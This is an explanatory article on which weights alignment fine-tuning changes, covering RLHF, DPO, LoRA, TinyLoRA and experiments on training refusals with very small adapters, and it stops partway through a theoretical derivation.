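# Which parts of a network alignment fine-tuning changes, and what the frozen weights keep

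## What does it mean to change only part of a network?

Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, declines harmful requests and gives the kind of answer people prefer. It starts from a base model, a neural network already trained to predict text (a stage called pretraining). A base model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Very often, though, developers let training change only a small share of the weights, or they add a small set of new numbers to the network and keep the original weights fixed. Weights that training may not change are called frozen weights.

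Researchers first trained only part of a network to save memory, but the practice also matters for understanding what alignment training does. If a few million trained parameters can make a network of many billions behave like a careful assistant, then most of the assistant's computation still uses weights from before alignment, and those weights may keep old behaviour along with old knowledge. How seriously to take that possibility depends partly on what researchers mean by "a small part", a phrase they use loosely.

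### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each token, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token. In the influential paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call what passes between the layers the residual stream. At each position in the text, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a matrix multiplication, computes a result, and adds it to the stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

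*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a Llama-type model whose stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers running through 32 layers. The arithmetic below uses these dimensions.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets out in its review of the architecture. The query and key matrices together fix how strongly a position draws on each earlier position. The value and output matrices fix what the head copies from there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. In most recent models it has the gated form that Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, write as

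$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big[\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}})\big]\,W_{\text{down}}$$

where $x$ is the vector from the stream, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Two matrices expand the vector into a much longer one, whose entries are the MLP's neurons, and the third matrix compresses it back to the width of the stream.

The entries of all these matrices are weights, which are the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the network computes from a particular prompt. Training changes the weights, and the activations change as a result, so even a frozen layer can behave differently after training. If training alters layer 3, for example, every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output, even if its own weights stay the same. The earlier layers compute exactly what they did in the base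 model on the same text if training alters only the last few layers.

### How alignment fine-tuning works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure into three phases. First comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

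$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

The classic algorithm for this last phase is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under a slightly older copy, and clips that ratio so that a large change in a single update doesn't improve the training objective further. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) counts at least four networks that PPO holds in memory at once: the model in training (the actor), the frozen reference, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO),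 a later variant common in training models to reason, omits the critic and instead samples several answers to the same prompt, scoring each against the group's average.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution: the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves a loss that contains only the two language models:

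$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho_w-\log\rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The ratio $\rho$ is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each step raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues say that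 a version without that weighting could make the model degenerate.

All of these procedures produce a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Developers decide separately which weights to update, and they first based that decision on cost.

### Sparrow's shared trunk

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow is an early case of alignment training on part of a very large model. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built it from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. Whenever they fine-tuned, they froze the bottom 64 layers and trained only the final 16. Human raters chose between candidate answers and, separately, tried to make the agent break a written rule, such as a ban on threatening statements. The team trained reward models on data from both tasks, then used reinforcement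 learning to train the agent to score well on those models. The method was advantage actor-critic (a simpler relative of PPO), with a penalty for drifting from the initial model.

DeepMind did this to save memory. Reinforcement learning required the agent, its value estimate, the fixed initial model and several reward models to be on the same hardware, and each was the size of Chinchilla. Because they all had the same lowest 64 layers, DeepMind kept one copy of those layers and gave each model its own top 16, an arrangement it called a hydra. This let five models fit, using 144 layers in total instead of the 400 that five full copies would have needed.

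The finished Sparrow agent broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so, a clear improvement on a Chinchilla that was only prompted. Training the top fifth of the network was therefore enough to change its behavior substantially. By simple proportion, that fifth holds about 14 billion weights, more than many complete models. The result doesn't show that alignment resides in the top fifth of a network, because the team chose those layers to save memory, before it had any results.

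### Adapters, bias terms and LoRA

Freezing whole layers is one of several ways to change only part of a network. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for such methods, describes them all as training either a subset of the existing parameters or entirely new ones, while the other original parameters stay fixed.

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) added new parameters to BERT, an earlier transformer that researchers used mainly to classify text. They inserted two small modules, called adapters, into every layer. Each adapter projects its input from $d$ numbers down to a much smaller number $m$, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to $d$, and adds the result to its input. Each adapter has $2md+d+m$ parameters, or 135,184 for a width of 4,096 and a bottleneck of 16. The projections start near zero, so at first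 each adapter passes its input through almost unchanged and the network behaves almost as it did before. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, BERT scored 80.0 with adapters amounting to 3.6% of its parameters, compared with 80.4 with full fine-tuning.

Houlsby and colleagues also tried training only the top layers. On GLUE, scores fell steeply as they trained fewer layers. On 17 other classification tasks, training the best number of top layers for each task, about half the network on average, gave slightly higher accuracy than training all of it (74.0% against 73.7%). Whether training the top layers was enough depended on the task, which is another reason for caution about Sparrow.

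*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only BERT's existing biases and the final classifier. A bias is a vector added to the result of a matrix multiplication, whatever the input, and the biases make up less than 0.1% of BERT's parameters. Training this way brought the larger BERT to an average of 84.2 on GLUE's validation data, compared with 84.1 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better when there was more training data, and *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026), reviewing such methods, reports that bias-only tuning reached just 61% of full fine-tuning's performance on machine translation. The method can't be used on many Llama-type models because their matrix multiplications have no biases.

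The method that prevailed is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapter's rank, $r$, is usually small. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from the original network. Hu and colleagues applied adapters only to the attention matrices and kept the MLPs frozen. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file they had to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

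Unlike inserted modules, LoRA doesn't have to slow the network down after training. A module with a nonlinear function must run as an extra step, and Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21 to 30% on single short inputs in a mid-sized GPT-2. The LoRA product is a matrix of the same shape as $W$, so one can add it to $W$ after training and run the network at its old speed. Subtracting the product later recovers the original matrix, apart from rounding.

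This reversibility made LoRA a successor to Sparrow's trunk. When an adapter is the only difference between the actor and the reference model, switching it off turns the actor into the reference, so no second copy is needed. Santacroce and colleagues ran PPO on a single base model with two adapters, one for the actor and one for the critic. With both switched off, the same network served as the reference and reward models. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, they reported that PPO with plain LoRA needs 68 gigabytes of memory and estimated that ordinary PPO needs about 220. They considered ordinary PPO too expensive to run in full, so their experiments do not compare the quality of the two.

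By 2026, smaller projects commonly combined PPO and LoRA. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends this combination for models of about 7 billion weights on a single graphics processor. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning in PPO training of a Llama model of that size. Large developers seldom publish which weights of their flagship models they train, so it is hard to tell how common the combination is among them.

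### Few parameters, few changes, low rank

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for that matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.78% as many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same count as an illustration. At rank 1, the adapter has 8,192 parameters, or 0.05%. In a model with 32 layers and four attention matrices of this size in each, rank-16 adapters on all 128 matrices have exactly as many parameters as one of the matrices. Some adapters are much smaller, such as the one with thirteen parameters in the title of *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026).

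From these numbers it is tempting to infer that LoRA alters 0.78% of the weights. It can alter all of them. Take a matrix of four rows and four columns and a rank-1 adapter with $\alpha/r = 1$:

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&-0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&-0.1&0.3\\0.2&0.4&-0.2&0.6\\-0.1&-0.2&0.1&-0.3\\0.3&0.6&-0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Eight trained numbers have produced sixteen nonzero changes, so adding this product to any $W$ changes every entry. But the product's rank, the number of independent directions in which it acts, is only 1, because every row is a multiple of the same row. For any input $x$, the adapter computes a single number, $Ax$, and adds that multiple of the fixed vector $B$ to the output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore move a matrix's output only along one line.

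Now take an update that touches only the diagonal:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0&0\\0&0.2&0&0\\0&0&-0.1&0\\0&0&0&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Only four of the sixteen weights change, but no row of $D$ is a combination of the others, so $D$ has rank four, the highest possible. In a full-size matrix, an update can change a much smaller fraction of the weights and still have the highest possible rank.

| Update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Parameters trained | Weights that can end up different | Highest possible rank |
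|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 16, merged | 131,072 | 16,777,216 | 16 |
| LoRA, rank 1, merged | 8,192 | 16,777,216 | 1 |
| Diagonal only | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The diagonal case has a practical counterpart in *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which trains 1 to 2% of the existing weights and leaves the others unchanged. The method was designed to let phones switch quickly between adapters, which is awkward with a merged LoRA update because it overwrites the whole matrix. One of its patterns combines some rows or columns with the diagonal, included to make the update high in rank. On commonsense reasoning tests with two 7-billion-weight Llama models, the sparse updates scored up to 2.7% better than LoRA. Low rank is therefore one way to limit the number of trained weights, and networks can learn well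 without it.

"Few trainable parameters", "few changed weights" and "low rank" are different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A trainable parameter may also stay the same during training. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that the biases of the attention keys did not change in training. A key bias adds the same amount to every score that a position gives to the others, and converting the scores into proportions cancels that amount, so adjusting the bias would not change the output. Reinforcement learning can likewise leave most of the stored values unchanged in full fine-tuning, where every weight is trainable.

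### Three senses of "where the change is"

Statements about location are ambiguous in a similar way. A report that alignment sits in certain layers may mean that training those layers alone is enough to produce the behaviour, which one tests by freezing all the other weights and training. It may mean that the weights in those layers differ most between the base model and the tuned one, which one measures by subtracting the old matrices from the new. Or it may mean that those layers cause the behaviour, which one tests by intervening on them while the finished model runs and checking whether this brings out or suppresses the behaviour.

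Sufficiency is the weakest evidence of a unique location, because many different sets of weights may suffice. In the BitFit experiments, the smaller BERT averaged 62.1 on GLUE with its body frozen and 82.3 after full fine-tuning. Training the biases raised the average to 82.4, while training an equally small set of parameters, picked at random from the whole network, raised it to 78.5. The biases were clearly the better choice, but the random set still recovered about four fifths of the gain from full fine-tuning, even though a random sample is not a plausible location for the tasks.

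Subtraction has a different weakness, because it measures how far the weights moved but not whether the movement matters. A small change may alter the network's decision, while a larger one may have no effect because no later layer uses the directions it changed.

The usual tool for finding causes is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one form of it, causal tracing, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", scrambles the vectors for the subject, and then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time to see where the right answer comes back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, report that scrambling cut the probability of "Seattle" in this example from 0.923 to 0.001. They also found, for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, that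 the layers tracing picks out are not the best ones to edit to replace a stored fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of the edits, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

That experiment concerned single facts in an older model, and alignment may be different. But it does show that the place where a signal passes through a network need not be the place to change the weights. One likely reason is that a layer may matter in a running network merely because it collects what earlier layers have produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a method to distinguish components that produce a signal from those that collect it, in models tuned to follow instructions. They first extracted a direction in the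 residual stream that distinguishes prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. The tuned model's activations line up with this direction more closely than the base model's do. They then replaced the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time in the base model with the tuned weights, and measured what share of the gap between the models this closed. In a parallel test, they copied the component's activations instead of its weights.

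The two tests identified different parts of the network. The weights that carried the change were mostly in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle of the network gathered and routed the resulting signal, and later components turned it into words. A researcher who patched only activations could easily have credited the middle heads with a change that training had made in shallower layers. The measure records only the recovery of an internal signal, and transplanting one neuron into a base model does not make the model follow instructions.

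Some methods use differences in activations to choose which parts of a network to train. Behrouzi and colleagues look for neurons whose activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, group those that respond similarly, and train one shared update per group while the rest of the network stays frozen. With 0.4 million trainable parameters on average, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 44.5% to 1.1% across their text-only models. Training these neurons is evidently enough to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. But the neurons are selected because their activations correlate with the type of prompt, which doesn't establish whether they were responsible for the model's refusals before training.

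## How few trainable parameters are enough?

Researchers were measuring how little fine-tuning needs before LoRA existed. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, took over a measure called intrinsic dimension from earlier work on neural networks. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters with which training can still reach a satisfactory result. To estimate it, they trained language models inside a random subspace:

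$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of all $D$ pretrained weights, $v$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Training starts at $v=0$, which gives the pretrained model. Changing one entry of $v$ can change every weight in the network, in proportions set by $P$, so intrinsic dimension counts trained parameters rather than changed weights.

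They define a satisfactory result as 90% of the score that full fine-tuning reaches. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. This standard is fairly lenient, because on a balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing scores 50%, reaching 76.5% takes only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with about 355 million weights, reached the target with roughly 200 trainable parameters on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed about 800 on a similar test with 363,000 training pairs. The much smaller BERT-Base needed about 1,600 and 8,000 on the same two tests. These are upper bounds, since a random subspace is unlikely to be the best one. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps on six tasks. The intrinsic dimension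 fell steadily, although the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. This suggests that pretraining reduces the number of parameters needed to learn a new task. Across existing models, larger ones also tended to need fewer parameters.

All of these tasks ask for a single label. An assistant has to write whole answers, so the figures don't carry over directly.

### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

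*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is a test much closer to current practice. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. For every condition, they tried a range of learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and kept the best. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate would put one of the two at a disadvantage.

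The supervised fine-tuning experiments used Tulu 3, a collection of instruction-following examples, and OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with higher ranks falling behind later. They kept improving after that, but gained less from each further example.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. The team trained the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH, rewarding only correct final answers. They used Llama because Qwen's developers had included data in pretraining to improve its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment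 with a Qwen3 base model of the same size, on a harder collection called DeepMath, progress was again nearly identical at different ranks and with full fine-tuning.

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some settings when batches were large. Raising the rank didn't fix the problem with large batches. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, which is how Hu and colleagues first used LoRA, learned less than adapters on the MLPs, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion at rank 256 on attention, 0.24 billion at rank 128 on the MLPs). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters gave no further improvement. So we can't judge whether an adapter is big enough from its parameter count alone.

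### How much a reward can teach

Thinking Machines Lab had expected the reinforcement learning result, because of a calculation about information. In the simplest policy gradient method, the update from one sampled answer is

$$G = S\cdot A, \qquad S=\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer})$$

where $S$ is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely and $A$, the advantage, is how far its reward lies above or below the average. $S$ depends on the model and on the answer it happened to produce, but not on what the reward favours. All the information about the reward has to come through the single number $A$. If $A$ can take $B$ distinguishable values, an answer supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits, which is one bit when answers are simply right or wrong. When the model gets everything wrong, $A$ is always zero and there is nothing to learn from.

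The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, so at one bit per answer it could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of the Llama model has nearly ten times as many parameters, about 3 million. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 answers each, which could supply at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results too. Supervised learning can supply far more bits per answer. Memorising ordinary text takes roughly one bit per token, so an example answer of a thousand tokens may contain a thousand bits, though much of that is wording the model doesn't need to learn.

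By the same reasoning, the reinforcement learning phase of preference tuning should need little capacity. A reward model grades each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, but even 256 distinguishable grades would amount to only 8 bits per answer. The earlier imitation phase could need much more capacity. Applying this reasoning to alignment is an inference, since the experiments rewarded only correct mathematics.

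### Thirteen parameters

Three million parameters are few beside eight billion, but the calculation suggests that fewer might do. Ordinary LoRA can't go much lower, because even at rank 1 it needs two full-length vectors for every matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, from researchers at Meta, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, removes this limit with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

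TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition of the frozen matrix $W$, which splits it into separate channels. Each channel measures how much of one direction the input contains (a column of $V$), multiplies that amount by a fixed strength (an entry of $\Sigma$), and adds the result to the output along another direction (a column of $U$). TinyLoRA uses only the $r$ strongest channels, with $r=2$ in the main experiments. An existing method, LoRA-XS, trains an $r\times r$ matrix that mixes these channels, which takes four numbers per weight matrix when $r=2$. TinyLoRA instead makes the mixing matrix a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only the coefficients, $v_1$ to $v_u$.

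Suppose the two channels have strengths 10 and 6, and an input contains amounts 1 and 2 of their directions. The frozen matrix then produces 10 and 12 along the two output directions. With one trained number, $v_1=0.01$, and

$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\1&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

the mixing step gives $0.01\times(0.5-2)=-0.015$ and $0.01\times(1+0.4)=0.014$. Multiplying by the strengths gives $-0.15$ and $0.084$, so the outputs shift to 9.85 and 12.084. Training can make this shift larger, smaller or opposite in sign, but its proportions for a given input are fixed.

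Finally, TinyLoRA can reduce the number of trainable parameters by using the same $v$ in every weight matrix. Without sharing, a Llama model with 80 layers and seven weight matrices per layer would need at least 560 parameters, one for each matrix. The shared numbers act differently in each matrix because each matrix has its own channels.

Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the GSM8K score of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. When the same model learned by imitating written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and supervised learning needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* attributes the difference to the quality of the training signal, because imitation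 trains the model to reproduce a solution's incidental phrasing as well as its method, while the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

The GSM8K run sampled 7,500 problems four times each in three passes. At one bit per answer, its rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, but thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208. Most of that information was evidently redundant or unnecessary, so one bit per answer is a very loose upper bound on what a model has to learn.

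The paper suggests that training 26 bytes of parameters was enough because the model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. A second set of experiments, with a baseline taken from other researchers' work, offers some support. There, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, instead of 76%, and training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8%. Some of the jump from 76% in the first experiments may therefore reflect how the model was prompted and how it set out its answers. Training still helped on harder problems. The model's average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

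Small updates worked only on sufficiently large models. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trainable parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance, the same trend that Aghajanyan and colleagues had found in far smaller networks. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Part of the reason may be that Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

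### How far the result travels

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) repeated the TinyLoRA experiments on ten models from four families. For the Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion weights, training four parameters raised the score on 500 MATH problems by 6.9 percentage points, and training 256 raised it by 16.9. An ordinary LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5. But base models of similar size from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points with up to four trained parameters.

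Poor training might have explained that failure, since following a gradient with noisy rewards can miss a good solution. To check, Kulkarni and colleagues searched for good parameter values directly, which was feasible with so few parameters. They tried candidates and fitted a statistical model to the scores. On the Qwen base model this search beat GRPO, with a gain of 10.3 points from four parameters. On the other three models it did no better than GRPO. Their small random subspaces apparently contained little improvement to find, so the thirteen-parameter result is evidence about Qwen and mathematics, and much weaker evidence about language models in general.

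Yin, Wu and colleagues are more sceptical of tiny adapters in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025). They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as rewards for correct answers, to compare more than twelve methods on two Qwen models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output. They conclude that rank 1 and other extreme reductions severely limit what such a model can learn. In their main comparison, the starting model averaged 40.5%, full fine-tuning 44.9% and rank-32 LoRA 42.5%. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices, averaged 40.7%. However, they used one learning rate for all methods, and Thinking Machines Lab's results indicate that the best rate depends heavily on the method. The starting model also left little room for improvement, since even full fine-tuning gained only 4.4 points. These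 results are a reason not to treat rank 1 as a safe default, but they are weak evidence that rank 1 lacks the capacity for RLVR.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took TinyLoRA beyond mathematics in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version of the model to match it, token by token, on answers the TinyLoRA model had written. Across mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the TinyLoRA version kept 84 to 97% of the larger adapter's performance. This also qualifies the claim that tiny updates need reinforcement learning. Token-by-token guidance is a dense signal, yet in mathematics it gave about 10% higher training rewards than applying reinforcement learning to TinyLoRA directly. Imitation may be harmed more by training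 on text someone else wrote than by the amount of information in that text.

### Preference tuning with a small adapter

None of those tasks is alignment. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation...* (2023), Sun, Gupta and Iyyer ran an early direct test on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ran the PPO phase on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in total, about 0.2% of the model. Language models, standing in for human judges, compared the answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The LoRA model won 47.5% of the comparisons, and a published model that had gone through PPO with full fine-tuning won 46.7%.

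The two figures are not quite a controlled comparison. Full fine-tuning needed eight GPUs and the researchers had two, so they relied on the published model, which had also trained for fewer steps. Both models started PPO from the same checkpoint, which had already undergone full supervised fine-tuning and won 37.0% of its comparisons. The small adapter therefore accounts for only about the last ten points of the improvement from base model to assistant.

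Sun and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which others had considered essential, and the win rate rose slightly to 48.2%. They suspected that LoRA limits drift by itself because it leaves most of the network unchanged, but they couldn't test this without a full fine-tuning run. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, using models of 1 to 3 billion weights and short GRPO runs on reasoning tasks. LoRA kept its accuracy without the penalty, and the trained model's output probabilities moved further from the original's as the rank increased. They also derived an upper limit on the drift that rises with rank, though only for a one-layer network. A low rank therefore seems to limit how much the model changes, as well as saving memory.

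### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on safety. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, so developers add a further round of safety training. That round tends to damage the model's reasoning, which earlier work called the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman asked whether a smaller update would avoid this damage.

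The experiments used three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Each was trained by supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning took five passes over the data, and LoRA, with rank-1 adapters on the MLPs only, took ten. A separate safety model judged the answers to 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test and to a second set covering 14 kinds of harm. Mathematics, science and programming tests measured how much reasoning ability remained.

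Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model in programming, and small improvements in others. This pattern held for all three models and both safety tests. In the 14-billion-parameter model, no rank above 1 gave a clearly better balance between safety and reasoning, and rank 1 gave the best balance on competition mathematics.

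Xue and Mirzasoleiman then reduced the adapter further. Adapters on only the MLPs' up-projections ($W_{\text{up}}$) did as well as adapters on the full MLPs and somewhat better on the programming tests, while adapters on only the down-projections ($W_{\text{down}}$) did clearly worse. When they restricted the adapters to 16 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 48 layers, the middle layers (17 to 32) worked best. Adapters on these layers matched adapters on the whole network in mathematics and science and did slightly worse in programming. Using 16 early or 16 late layers gave a worse balance. These comparisons show only where adapters are sufficient to produce the change.

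This was supervised training, which should need more capacity than reinforcement learning. Rank 1 was probably enough because a set of answers that are all refusals contains little information beyond the decision to refuse. In *LoRA Without Regret*, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity on Tulu 3, which covers many kinds of instructions. Refusal is also a narrow part of alignment, and the experiments tested it on plain requests, not jailbreaks, so a model with a rank-1 update might refuse as often as a fully fine-tuned one but be easier to jailbreak.

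### The cost of spare rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of why a smaller update would do less damage. They use a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The matrix starts as $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, the perfect solution to an old task (which represents reasoning), and then learns a new task (which represents refusal) with solution $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$. Each task's inputs vary strongly along that task's own directions and have only weak noise elsewhere. The theory assumes that the two tasks share no directions.

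The correct output for the new task doesn't depend on the noise, so the optimal matrix for that task ignores every direction that contains only noise, including all the directions the old task uses. Full fine-tuning to this optimum therefore erases $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ completely, and the error on the old task rises to at least $C$, the error of a zero matrix.

A rank-$r$ adapter can change the matrix in only $r$ directions, and training spends them where they reduce the error most. Under the theory's assumptions, learning the new task always pays better than removing noise. If the new task needs $r_{\text{ft}}$ directions, only the spare ones, $\Delta=r-r_{\text{ft}}$, go to erasing the old task. This gives

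$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{sr}(\Theta_{\text{base}})} + \text{a negligible term}$$

where $\operatorname{sr}$ is the stable rank, a matrix's squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared entries) divided by the square of its largest singular value. Unlike ordinary rank, it gives little weight to directions in which the matrix hardly acts. One direction of strength 10 and a hundred directions of strength 1 make an ordinary rank of 101, but a stable rank of only $(100+100)/100=2$.

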